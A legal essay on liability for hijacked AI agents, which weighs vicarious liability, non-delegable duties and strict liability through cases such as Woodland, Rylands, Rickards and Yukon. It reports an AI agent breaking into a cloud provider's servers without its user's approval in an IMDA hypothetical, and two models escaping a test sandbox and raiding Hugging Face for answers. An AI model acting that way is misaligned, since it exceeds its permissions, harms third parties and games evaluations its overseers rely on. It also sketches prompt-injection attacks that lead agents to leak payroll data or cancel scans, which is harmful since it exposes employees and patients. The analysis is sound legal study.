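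In a hijacking, the developer's influence matters most when the agent reads the planted line, because the developer, rather than the bookkeeping firm, taught the agent how to rank competing instructions. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), an English court held that two businesses shared vicarious liability for a flood caused by a fitter's mate, because both had been entitled to supervise him. A court that extended vicarious liability to AI agents could likewise hold both the firm and the developer liable to the victims.

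In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should judge what they do by objective standards such as reasonableness. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that design and use them. This would remove the firm's best argument from *Morrisons*, because an agent with no purposes of its own cannot go on a frolic. A court would ask only whether it was reasonable to email the payroll file while processing invoices, though it would still have to choose between a human and a machine standard of reasonableness.

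### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries

Courts can also avoid the comparison with employees by treating a system's output as the company's own. The best-known example is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

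The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It replied that the chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" (Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, 2024), and that it made no difference whether the information came from the chatbot or from an ordinary page. California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute.

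The decision is less strict than those remarks may suggest. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02. Lenczner Slaght (2024) adds that the tribunal apparently had no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had designed it. It therefore had little reason to consider what a careful airline would have done to prevent the mistake, which would be the main issue if an AI agent were hijacked.

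English courts have not yet gone as far. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reported in early 2026 that no English authority treats an AI tool's statement as made on a company's behalf in a negligent misstatement claim. The Taskforce thought a court would be more likely to do so if the company had presented the chatbot as its authorised representative. This reasoning resembles apparent authority and would help the client who received the false email about bank details. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise companies to warn users that a chatbot's answers may be wrong and do not represent the company's views. A warning on the bookkeeping agent's emails might weaken the client's claim, but it could hardly affect employees who never received it.

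On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court went further and held Google directly liable for summaries that its search engine had generated about two publishing companies. The summaries connected the publishers with subscription scams run by other firms. German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries that became liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the Munich court saw an AI summary as Google's own content because Google had introduced the system, controlled its algorithms and produced a new text with it.

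According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave three reasons. Google's system had answered in its own words and structure. Most important to the court, it had made claims that appeared in none of the pages it cited. The publishers would also have had little protection otherwise, since they could not sue the cited websites for claims those websites had never made.

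These reasons fit a hijacking unevenly:

- The first applies well if an agent composes a misleading email, and less well if it merely attaches a payroll file.
- The second may point the other way. The Munich court blamed Google for inventing something that was in no source, while a hijacked agent does what a source told it to do. The court also thought Google could have checked its summaries against the cited pages, but checking the agent's action against the invoice would only lead back to the planted line.
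- The third supports the victims in practice. They do have a legal claim against the attacker, unlike the publishers against the cited websites, but they will rarely be able to collect anything.

Unlike Google, which built and ran its system, a bookkeeping firm that rents an agent does not control the agent's algorithms, though it has introduced the agent into its clients' affairs. The court's emphasis on control might therefore lead a claimant to pursue the developer instead.

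The ruling is also an interim injunction, an order to stop repeating the claims while the dispute continues. German courts can grant such orders without finding fault, but tort damages normally require it. For now, the Munich decision is therefore stronger authority for making a company withdraw a false statement than for making it compensate the victims of a crime. Security Management reported that Google planned to appeal. Vetrugno sees several German courts converging on similar liability, and the Federal Court of Justice may consider the question in an appeal from a related case in Hamm.

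In England, it could still matter a great deal to the employees whether the agent's conduct is treated as the firm's own. If emailing the payroll file counts as the firm's act, it could be the positive act that *Warren v DSG Retail* requires for misuse of private information, and the employees would be close to winning without proving carelessness. They would again have to argue about the firm's security if it counts as the attacker's act.

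The Taskforce's discussion of causation is consistent with both views. Freshfields reports that the statement compares a criminal's misuse of AI to a stabbing, for which the knife's maker is not generally liable. A deployer would likewise probably not be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the deployer should have prevented the misuse. But the Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

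A hijacking has features of both. The attacker chose the harm, and the agent worked out how to cause it. The comparison with a knife is weak for a deployer in any case, because a knife maker has no say in how the knife is used after selling it. The bookkeeping firm was still running the agent, with its own credentials, when the payroll file went out.

### Arguing about what the agent's job was

If courts extended vicarious liability to agents, a careful firm would have to pay for some hijackings it could not have prevented at reasonable cost. Like strict liability, this would give the firm a reason to restrict the agent as well as defend it, but a weaker one, because the firm might persuade a court that the agent had been on a frolic.

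In the economic example, wide authority is worth $90,000 a year to the firm, but it requires $80,000 of defences and leaves $40,000 of expected harm. A capped agent needs no added defences and leaves $20,000 of expected harm. Suppose the firm is liable whenever it is negligent, and is also vicariously liable if the court finds that the agent was doing its assigned work. If the chance of that finding is *q*, wide authority costs the firm $80,000 + $40,000*q*, and the capped agent costs it $20,000*q*. The extra cost of wide authority is therefore $80,000 + $20,000*q*, which exceeds the $90,000 benefit only if *q* is more than one half. A firm that thinks the finding is less likely than not will remove the cap, even though society would be better off if the firm kept it.

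If a hijacking caused a $2 million loss, a careful firm could avoid paying any of it by showing that the agent had left its assigned work, so both sides would have reason to spend heavily on experts and lawyers. Much of the evidence would be in logs that the firm or its developer controls. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whichever of them failed to keep proper records, so a firm would at least not gain by losing them.

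The firm would also have a reason to define the agent's job narrowly on paper. It could write that the agent may only pay approved invoices and must never send payroll data to anyone, while still giving the agent access to the payroll records for convenience. After a leak, the firm would cite the written rule as proof that the agent had gone outside its job.

English law already resists that move for human staff. Lord Nicholls accepted as a fact of life that people acting for a business will sometimes "defy express instructions", and thought the business should usually bear the risk. But an earlier case that Lord Reed relied on gives the firm's argument some support. An employee whose job was to value property made a careless valuation without his employer's permission and not on its behalf, and the employer was not liable.

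A better test for agents would be based on their permissions. If a court treated everything the agent could access as part of its assigned work, the firm could reduce its liability only by blocking the agent's access to the payroll records, which is the precaution most likely to prevent the leak. This test would depart from *Morrisons*, where access to the data was not enough to make the employer liable. The departure may be justified, since Skelton needed the payroll data to do his job and the bookkeeping agent did not need it to pay invoices.

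Under the law as the Taskforce describes it, the firm is vicariously liable for a bookkeeper who carelessly approves a fraudulent payment, but not for an agent that makes the payment alone. This makes the incentives worse in one respect, because the firm could escape vicarious liability by removing the human check. The victims would then have to prove that the firm was negligent in running the agent without that check.

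## Woodland v Essex: duties that cannot be handed to an AI agent

On 5 July 2000 a ten-year-old girl from Whitmore Junior School got into difficulties during a class swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon, Essex. Rescuers resuscitated her, but she suffered a serious brain injury. She later alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been careless. Essex County Council, the authority responsible for the school, employed neither of them. They came from Direct Swimming Services, an independent business the council had hired to give the lessons.

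Vicarious liability does not extend to truly independent contractors, so the girl argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. Two lower courts rejected the argument without a trial, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), also reported as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*. The judges had no findings about what happened at the pool, so they decided only that the council would be liable if the teacher or the lifeguard had been careless, even if it had chosen the business sensibly.

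### Five features

Lord Sumption put aside older cases about hazardous work and said that the remaining cases share five features:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable, or relies on the defendant for protection against injury. Patients and children qualify, and prisoners and care home residents probably do too.
2. The two already have a relationship that puts the claimant in the defendant's custody or care. A court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
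3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses employees or outsiders.
4. The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is an integral part of that duty, along with the custody or care that goes with it.
5. The third party has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral respect.

Swimming lessons were part of the teaching the school had undertaken to provide. A school is not liable for the carelessness of a zoo that pupils visit with their teachers, because it does not hand control of the children to the zoo. Nor is it liable for a contractor's carelessness if its own duty was only to arrange a service. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm's carelessness, because the authority had a duty to arrange and pay for the children's transport but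 no duty to drive them.

Lady Hale imagined three girls who are hurt in carelessly run swimming lessons. Amelia's private school has promised her parents by contract to take care. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school uses a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she alone could not sue her school. Lady Hale thought ordinary people would find that result perplexing.

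Belinda's school is liable for a wrong committed by its employee, even if it has broken no duty of its own. Clara's school has broken its own duty to see that whoever gave the lesson took care, even if the school itself was not careless. If the teacher and lifeguard were both careful and Clara was hurt anyway, her school would not be liable. Lord Blackburn set the same limit in 1883, in a case about a builder who cut into a wall shared by two houses. The owner who hired the builder had to see that the work was done with reasonable skill and care, but did not guarantee that the neighbour's side would be undamaged.

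### The Taskforce's hospital

Mills & Reeve point out that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's consultation draft discussed only vicarious liability. The final statement of July 2026 added non-delegable duties, giving the example of an NHS trust that cannot escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. According to Mandagere, this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has assumed responsibility to provide, which is Lord Sumption's fourth feature. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

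The example is of limited help with a hijacking. It assumes that the defect was the developer's fault, so somebody was careless. The statement as a whole also covers only non-deliberate harm, whereas an attacker intends harm.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to read incoming test reports and schedule scans for patients on its wards. An attacker plants an instruction in a report from an outside clinic, which makes the agent cancel a patient's urgent scan. The patient has a stroke that doctors could have prevented if they had seen the scan. The hospital had chosen the agent carefully and supervised it sensibly.

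The patient is vulnerable, is in the hospital's care and has no say in how the hospital schedules scans. But the agent is software, so it is not a third party in the legal sense and cannot be negligent. The attacker is a person, but the hospital delegated nothing to them. A court would have to decide whether a deliberate crime can breach the duty, and then whose lack of care counts.

### A deliberate crime can breach the duty

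In 1969 a Catholic priest in New South Wales repeatedly sexually assaulted a 13-year-old boy at the priest's residence. The boy, known in court as AA, sued the diocese more than fifty years later. He could not rely on vicarious liability, because Australian courts confine it to employment. He also had to overcome *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), in which four of seven judges had held that a non-delegable duty cannot cover an intentional crime. Some of them feared that schools would otherwise be liable for harm to pupils that they could not have prevented.

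In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), decided on 11 February, the High Court of Australia overturned that part of *Lepore*. Three judges, writing jointly, reasoned that a person who deliberately injures a child in their care has obviously failed to take reasonable care of the child. They also found it incoherent to exclude crimes from non-delegable duties when both vicarious liability and ordinary negligence can cover them. Two more judges agreed that a deliberate act can breach the duty, and the diocese lost. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) record that the other two dissented.

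The joint judgment answered the fear about insurers in two ways. An institution is liable only if it or its delegate failed to take reasonable care. It can also reduce the risk beforehand, for example by inspecting classrooms unannounced or forbidding teachers to see a pupil alone, though these precautions are no defence if a delegate still commits a wrong.

In English law, an intentional wrong can probably also breach a non-delegable duty. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, a case about abuse by foster parents, Lord Reed did not accept that a deliberate wrong can never breach such a duty.

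The joint judgment covered injuries by strangers as well as injuries by the diocese's delegates, such as the priest. If a priest had carelessly failed to stop someone else from hurting a child in the priest's care, the diocese would have been liable for that too. A hacker is a stranger to the hospital, so the patient does not have to show that the hacker was the hospital's delegate, only that a delegate carelessly let the hacker in.

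### Finding someone who failed to take care

The most orthodox approach is to treat the developer as the delegate and ask whether it was careless. The developer might have ignored a warning about planted text, as Cline did, or released an agent that could cancel urgent scans without anyone's approval. The hospital would then be liable for the developer's carelessness, just as the council would be for the lifeguard's. This approach fits all five features and the Taskforce's example.

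The hospital could object that it bought a tool and delegated nothing. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a splinter from a badly made metal tool injured a fitter's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that result for equipment provided to employees in 1969, but a hospital might still use the reasoning against a patient. The objection seems weak for an AI agent, because the agent schedules scans by itself, whereas the fitter did the work with the tool. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers is also involved every day. A hospital that installed free software and ran it itself would have a better case.

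The patient would also have to prove what the developer did wrong, although the developer would hold most of the evidence. Mandagere describes a principle that may help the patient: a court judges the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's breach caused a gap in the proof. The Taskforce's example is a developer that failed to record certain inputs when it should have. If the developer was careful and the attacker succeeded anyway, the patient would have no claim on this approach.

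A court could fill that gap by judging the agent's conduct as if a person had done the work. If a temporary clerk from an agency had cancelled the scan because of an instruction in a report, the hospital would almost certainly be liable. Lady Hale's argument about Clara applies here too, since patients would be perplexed to learn that their rights depended on whether a clerk or a program read the report. Lord Sumption reasoned that recognising the duty largely preserved a liability schools had always had, because their own staff once did most of the work they now contract out. The same is true of a hospital that replaces its clerks with software.

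Some case law supports this approach. Lord Sumption cited an earlier judge's view that a hospital can be liable for a careless member of staff who personally owed the patient no duty. The delegate therefore need not have committed a tort, whereas vicarious liability requires one and so cannot apply to software. The High Court of Australia also treated negligence as conduct that falls below an impersonal standard, not as a state of mind. But the judges in both cases were writing about people, and the joint judgment in *AA* defines a delegate as a person who performs a function for the holder of the duty. Applying the standard to software would be a new step for a court, though a fairly small one where the hospital already owes the patient the duty.

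The broadest approach would treat any failure of protection as a breach, so that the patient recovers whenever a hijacked agent causes harm. The authorities are against it. Lord Blackburn did not guarantee the neighbour protection from harm, and the High Court could reject the fear about insurers only because it still required someone to have failed to take care. Lord Sumption warned against letting the exception displace the rule that negligence depends on fault. The Taskforce likewise thought that liability without fault is generally unavailable outside a narrow area of product liability, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Making hospitals pay for every hijacking would therefore require a statute.

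### The American list

American law has no single test like Lord Sumption's. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm*, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, covers the subject in sections 57 to 65. Its general rule is that someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's torts. The exceptions include abnormally dangerous activities, work that poses a peculiar risk, certain duties of those who control premises, precautions that a statute or regulation requires, and contractors who appear to be the hirer's own staff.

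The last exception matters most to hospitals, because a patient in an emergency room may reasonably assume that an independent doctor works for the hospital. It would be harder to apply to software. The *Restatement* treats liability under these exceptions as vicarious, so the hirer is liable only if the contractor committed a tort. An American patient would therefore do best to look for carelessness by the developer. This part of the *Restatement* also deals with physical and emotional harm, so it is a poor basis for a claim over stolen money.

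### Which deployers owe the duty

Most companies that run AI agents owe no duty of this kind to the people their agents might harm.

| Deployer | Possible claimant | Is a non-delegable duty likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patient | Yes, for diagnosis and treatment |
| School | Pupil | Yes, for teaching and supervision, generally in school hours |
| Employer | Employee | Yes, for a safe system of work |
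| Care home or prison | Resident or prisoner | Probably, for their care |
| Retailer | Customer | No, in most cases |
| Bookkeeping firm | Client or its employees | Probably not |

Even when a deployer owes the duty, it covers only some of the deployer's activities. An employer would be responsible for a contractor's carelessness if a hijacked agent sent a forklift truck into a worker. It is much less likely to be responsible on this basis if the agent leaked the worker's bank details, because the duty concerns safety at work. UPMC's employees would therefore still have had to show that UPMC was careless with their data.

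The bookkeeping firm's client can get similar protection from its contract. Lord Sumption compared the non-delegable duty to a contract to do work carefully, in which the contractor normally promises that whoever does the work will be careful. Unless the contract says otherwise, the firm may be liable to its client for a developer's carelessness.

The client's employees have no contract with the firm, and they are not in its care. Their best precedent may be *Morris v C W Martin & Sons* (1966). A customer gave her mink fur to a furrier, who passed it to a specialist cleaner, whose employee stole it. The cleaner was liable to the owner although they had no contract, and the High Court of Australia now explains the case as a breach of a non-delegable duty. The employees similarly gave their details to an employer, which passed them to the firm. But the rules about looking after other people's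 goods do not obviously apply to information, and Lord Sumption's test concerns people who depend on the defendant for protection against injury. Australian courts describe the duty as covering a person "or property", so the employees' argument is slightly stronger there.

### Recovering the money from the developer

A hospital that is liable to its patient and has compensated them can use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 to recover a share from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The court sets the share according to each party's responsibility, and it can be the whole amount. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) mentions a contractual indemnity as the alternative.

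To claim from the developer, the hospital must show that the developer was itself liable to the patient. On the orthodox approach, the hospital has a good chance of showing this whenever it has to pay, because its own liability arises from the developer's carelessness. If a court instead judged the agent as if it were a clerk, the hospital might have to compensate a patient even though the developer had been careful, and could then claim only from the attacker.

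The developer might deny owing the patient a duty. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's suggestion that an application developer may owe one if it should have known that its product was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). A developer could hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable in 2026, but the maker of the underlying model might say it could not foresee a hospital connecting the model to its scan bookings. Pinsent Masons add that the Taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, which would help a hospital whose agent cancelled the scan on its own.

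### What the duty gives a hospital reason to do

Under ordinary negligence, a hospital that investigates a developer properly and supervises the agent sensibly has a complete defence. Under a non-delegable duty, it may still have to pay damages, so choosing carefully helps only if it leads to a safer product or to a developer that can afford to contribute to those damages. Lady Hale noted that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. A hospital that buys an agent from a small start-up may be in that position.

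The duty also gives the hospital more reason to control the agent, but the right to contribution can weaken that incentive. Suppose a careless developer's agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a £2 million injury, an expected loss of £20,000 a year. Having a nurse confirm every cancelled scan would remove the risk and cost £12,000 a year. The hospital would pay for this check if it expected to bear the full loss, but not if it expected to recover half from the developer, because the check would then save it only £10,000 a year. A court dividing the loss could correct this by counting the missing check against the hospital, since the check would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented.

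An institution may also try to avoid the duty by undertaking less. A school that uses an AI tutor in its lessons is teaching its pupils through the tutor, and would probably be responsible if the developer's carelessness let an attacker use it to harm a child. If the school only arranged a discount for families who wanted the same tutor at home, its position would be closer to that of the authority that hired the taxis. The children would face the same risk, but an injured child would have to sue the developer instead of the school.

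## Two sabotage cases: does strict liability for dangerous activities cover a stranger's attack?

If the bookkeeping firm, its staff and the agent's developer all took reasonable care, the employees whose payroll records leaked will probably recover nothing through negligence, vicarious liability or a non-delegable duty. Strict liability for dangerous things and activities might still help them. Courts have applied it to reservoirs, explosives and wild animals. But a hijacking is a deliberate attack, and courts have disagreed about whether the keeper of a dangerous thing must pay when a stranger sets it off.

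### From a reservoir to a filling station

John Rylands had a reservoir built in 1860 to supply his cotton mill. It sat above old mine shafts loosely filled with soil and rubbish. The weight of the water broke through the fill, and the water ran along disused tunnels and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands's engineer and contractor had been careless, but Rylands himself had not.

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords ruled for Fletcher and approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below that a person who brings onto land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. Lord Cranworth said that such a person is responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Recent disasters may have influenced the judges. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting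 reservoirs* (2026), two other reservoirs had burst in 1853 and 1864, killing 78 and 238 people.

Australia has since abandoned the rule, and English courts have narrowed it by requiring the type of harm to have been foreseeable. The latest restatement is the Privy Council's *Rubis Bahamas Ltd v Lillian Antoinette Russell (The Bahamas)* (2026). The Privy Council sits in London and hears final appeals from the Bahamas and some other countries. English courts do not have to follow its decisions but give them great weight.

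About 24,000 gallons of petrol leaked from a filling station in Nassau, and a neighbour sued the oil company Rubis. The company argued that filling stations are too common for strict liability. Lord Leggatt disagreed, because a specialised and exceptionally dangerous activity does not become safer for neighbours when more people take it up. In his view, a thing is dangerous if it would probably do severe damage once it escaped, however unlikely the escape. The Privy Council still allowed the company's appeal, because the trial judge had not decided on the evidence whether the petrol had reached the neighbour's land.

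American courts use a different test, from section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. In the text reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School, strict liability applies only if the activity creates a foreseeable and "highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not "one of common usage". Blasting is the standard example of an activity that meets both conditions. The English test depends instead on how much harm an escape would do.

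### A blocked washbasin

Harry Rickards held the lease of a building in Melbourne. One of his tenants, Lothian, kept a stock of school books on the second floor. On 18 August 1909 the caretaker checked the fourth-floor lavatory at 10.20 p.m. and found it in order. During the night someone rammed nails, penholders, string and soap into the basin's waste pipe and turned the tap full on. By morning the water had done £156 of damage to Lothian's stock.

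The jury found Rickards negligent for not installing a lead tray with a drain beneath the basin, but it also found that the flood was "the malicious act of some person". The Australian courts disagreed about whether these findings made him liable, and the Privy Council held in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913) that he was not.

Lord Moulton rejected the negligence claim because a tray protects against accidents, and whoever blocked the waste pipe could also have blocked the tray's drain. Lothian could have succeeded by proving that Rickards should have expected sabotage and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. He did not prove this, and nobody suggested a precaution that would have worked.

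*Rylands* did not help Lothian either. Lord Moulton held that a defendant has not "caused or allowed" water to escape if a stranger's malice was the real cause and the defendant was not at fault. English judges had already excused a landowner whose ornamental lakes burst their dams in an unprecedented rainstorm, and Lord Moulton thought a stranger's malicious act should excuse a defendant in the same way. Otherwise, a householder would have to pay for an explosion after a burglar left a gas tap open. He also reasoned, separately, that supplying water to a washbasin is an ordinary use of a building.

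### Eighty thousand pounds of explosives

On 7 December 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine north of Anchorage, Alaska. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged homes and other buildings within two miles, and some farther away. The federal government had set the land aside for storing explosives, and the nearest building used for anything else was more than 3,800 feet away. Du Pont leased the magazine and Yukon Equipment operated it.

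In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held both companies liable for the property damage without deciding whether either had been careless. The majority refused to consider whether the magazine was in a suitable place, because such questions "suggest a negligence standard". They saw the damage as a cost of the explosives business wherever the explosion happened. One judge would have weighed whether the site was suitable, along with other factors, but reached the same result.

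The companies argued that the thieves were a superseding cause, the American term for an intervening act that ends a defendant's liability. The Supreme Court of Alaska accepted that an attacker's act can excuse even a strictly liable defendant, but only if the event looks "highly extraordinary" in hindsight. This event did not, because intruders had broken into the companies' magazines at least six times before, as both companies knew, and thieves quite often destroy premises to hide their crimes. An explosion was also the harm that made storing explosives dangerous. The court concluded that a business that creates such a risk for its own benefit should bear the loss, rather than people whose only connection with the business is that it injured them.

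### What the two rules would do with a hijacking

The facts explain some of the difference. Nobody had warned Rickards of sabotage, and a washbasin is much less dangerous than a store of explosives. There had been six break-ins in the explosives case, so even Lord Moulton might have found the companies at fault for not guarding the magazine better.

But the two rules lead to different results for a defendant that expected an attack, took reasonable precautions and suffered one anyway. A careful deployer is in that position, because security agencies have publicly described how attackers plant instructions for agents to read. The table assumes that a court has already found the agent dangerous enough for strict liability.

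| What happened | Under *Rickards* | Under *Yukon* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did harm by itself, with no attacker | Liable | Liable |
| A careless firm's agent followed planted text | Probably liable | Liable |
| A careful firm's agent followed planted text | Not liable | Liable |
| A careful firm suffered a highly extraordinary attack | Not liable | Probably not liable |

Strict liability under *Rickards* is therefore close to negligence in hijacking cases. It helps victims mainly if the firm has to prove that an attacker was responsible. A third party's act is still a defence in English law, since Lord Leggatt listed it as one in *Rubis*. A statute that made deployers "strictly liable" without mentioning attackers might change very little for hijacking victims.

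Under the *Rickards* version, a firm would also have a strong reason to prevent its agent's own mistakes, but no reason to take more than reasonable care against planted text. After an accident, the firm would benefit from finding a suspicious line in something the agent had read, even if the agent had not followed it.

Lord Moulton's reasoning is less persuasive for agents than for plumbing. A tap has to be easy to reach, and he thought an owner was "powerless to prevent" someone from misusing it. The bookkeeping firm also cannot stop strangers from sending invoices, but it decides what its agent can do after reading them.

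### Does an agent count as dangerous?

The employees would have difficulty claiming under strict liability, whatever the attacker's role, because leaked bank details and a payment to the wrong account aren't physical harm. Lord Leggatt described *Rylands* as a rule about physical damage caused by a tangible thing that escapes from land, and section 20 also covers only physical harm. Someone whose house flooded because a hijacked agent opened a dam's gates would have a much better claim.

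If a legislature extended either test to financial losses and leaked data, a court would still have to decide which agents are dangerous enough to qualify. IMDA notes that an agent's tools usually determine both what it can do and how much harm results if someone compromises it. The English test fits agents well because it measures danger by how bad an escape would be. Under that test, a payment cap would make an agent less dangerous, but a better injection filter would not.

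A firm might avoid liability more easily under the American test. It could argue that reasonable care includes limiting the agent's authority, and that little risk remains after that. A claimant could reply that no filter reliably stops prompt injection, so any agent with wide authority remains risky. But the test requires the remaining risk to be highly significant, and nobody knows how often attackers succeed against well-run agents outside tests.

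The exemption for common activities could also defeat many claims. Shavell's *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018) explains that an activity is common if a large fraction of the community engages in it, and can be common even if only one company does it throughout the community, as with gas pipelines. American courts have treated operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and displaying fireworks as common. Using agents to sort email will surely qualify if it doesn't already. A claimant might do better by describing the activity more narrowly, for example as letting an agent pay out clients' money without approval, which may still be rare.

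Shavell thinks the exemption for common activities is a mistake, because an activity is just as dangerous when many people engage in it and does more harm in total. For AI agents, the exemption could mean that the first bookkeeper to grant an agent wide authority is strictly liable, but that no bookkeeper is once the practice becomes common. Shavell found no other country that requires the activity to be uncommon. In *Rubis*, Lord Leggatt cited the published version of Shavell's argument.

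Lord Leggatt did leave room for an exemption where an activity is widespread and not exceptionally dangerous. Neighbours who all have plumbing expose each other to similar risks, so each can reasonably put up with the others' leaks. Two firms whose agents exchange routine emails may be in the same position, but the employees are not, because they expose the bookkeeping firm to no comparable risk.

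*Rubis* also suggests that a developer could be liable together with the deployer. The oil company had leased the filling station to an operator that owned the petrol. The company was still potentially liable because it required the operator to sell the company's petrol and kept control over repairs to the tanks. A developer has similar control if it runs an agent on its own servers and is the only one able to fix it.

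### Wild and domestic agents

The law on animals offers another way to separate strict from fault-based liability. Someone who keeps a tiger may be strictly liable for the harm it does, while the owner of a domestic animal is usually liable only if they were at fault or knew the animal was dangerous. The Solicitors Journal reports that some commentators would treat a predictable, low-risk AI tool like a domestic animal and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions more like a wild one.

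A tiger always belongs in the dangerous group, but the same software can belong in either group depending on what it is able to do. The bookkeeping agent is fairly safe if it only drafts replies to suppliers, and much more dangerous if it can pay anyone any amount. Classifying agents by product name would therefore make little sense.

American animal law may be moving towards finer distinctions. *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a 2015 Washington State decision included in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, quotes a comment to the *Restatement* suggesting that courts might one day consider "particular genders" within a species, such as by treating bulls differently from cows. Classifying AI agents by their permissions would be a similar step.

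Knowledge of a danger is a less useful test for agents than for dogs. The owner of a dog that has bitten people knows something unusual about that dog. Every agent sometimes follows planted text, so a rule based on knowledge of this weakness would cover nearly all deployers or, if the weakness had to be unusual, nearly none.

### Alice's midnight booking

In a May 2026 discussion paper, IMDA compared negligence and strict liability using an example with no attacker. The paper followed three months of discussion among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. In the example, a company sells a personal assistant agent to a customer, Alice. She tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive, then tells it to book a place in a popular class when registration opens at midnight.

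The agent needs a document containing Alice's card details, but the cloud provider that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the provider's servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers later lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the break-in a serious step and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

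The provider and its customers would struggle to prove negligence. The company had no close relationship with them, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to everyone. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and expecting her to watch the agent constantly would defeat the purpose of having one. The browser tool had worked as its maker intended. Breaking into a server was also arguably too abnormal an escalation from booking a class for the loss to be foreseeable. The harm might have happened even if everyone had been careful.

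UK Human Rights Blog describes a similar incident about two months later, in which two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the problems OpenAI had set them. The blog recognises the case for a new form of strict liability but does not expect English courts to create one, because negligence law could cover most such incidents.

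The tort of trespass to goods, which protects belongings from interference, might cover some of the others. In 2026 an English court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately infecting a critic's phones with spyware. No court has decided whether the tort also covers an unintended intrusion by software.

### Objections to strict liability, and replies

The Singapore lawyers who favoured strict liability thought it would spare victims the cost of tracing a fault. They also thought clear rules could make people more confident about using agents, and give companies a reason to limit their products' functions and build better safeguards.

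One objection was that liability would be open-ended. Water from a reservoir floods the land below it, and the Alaskan explosion damaged an area a few miles across, but an agent can expose documents belonging to people all over the world. Some firms might stay out of a market rather than accept that risk. Limiting liability to foreseeable types of harm would not solve this problem, because identity theft is a foreseeable result of a data leak and may have thousands of victims.

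Another objection was moral hazard: people who do not pay for accidents may take less care to avoid them. If the company always paid, Alice might stop giving her agent sensible instructions. Shavell assumes that strict liability comes with a defence for the victim's own carelessness, which would at least reduce Alice's claim for her own losses. The objection has little force when the defendant is a deployer, because the firm that instructs the agent also pays for the harm.

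The lawyers also disagreed about whether to treat careful and careless companies alike. Some thought this would discourage companies from investing in safeguards. Others replied that a careful company should still pay, because it had released or used an agent knowing that agents are unpredictable. A careful company could also seek contributions from careless ones.

The group discussed several ways to limit strict liability, which would affect the bookkeeping firm differently.

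| Possible limit | Effect in the bookkeeping case |
|---|---|
| Cover only specific high-risk uses | The firm would be liable if payments or payroll counted as high-risk |
| Set a maximum sum | The firm would pay only part of a large loss |
| Cover only losses one or two "hops" away | The client could probably claim, but its employees might be too remote |
| Cover only business-to-consumer services | The firm would probably be exempt, because its clients are businesses |
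| Make one party pay first | Victims could claim from the firm, which would then seek contributions |

IMDA does not define a "hop". If the client is one hop from the agent and the client's employees are two hops away, a one-hop limit would exclude the employees, who most need the rule. Restricting the rule to consumer services would also exclude them.

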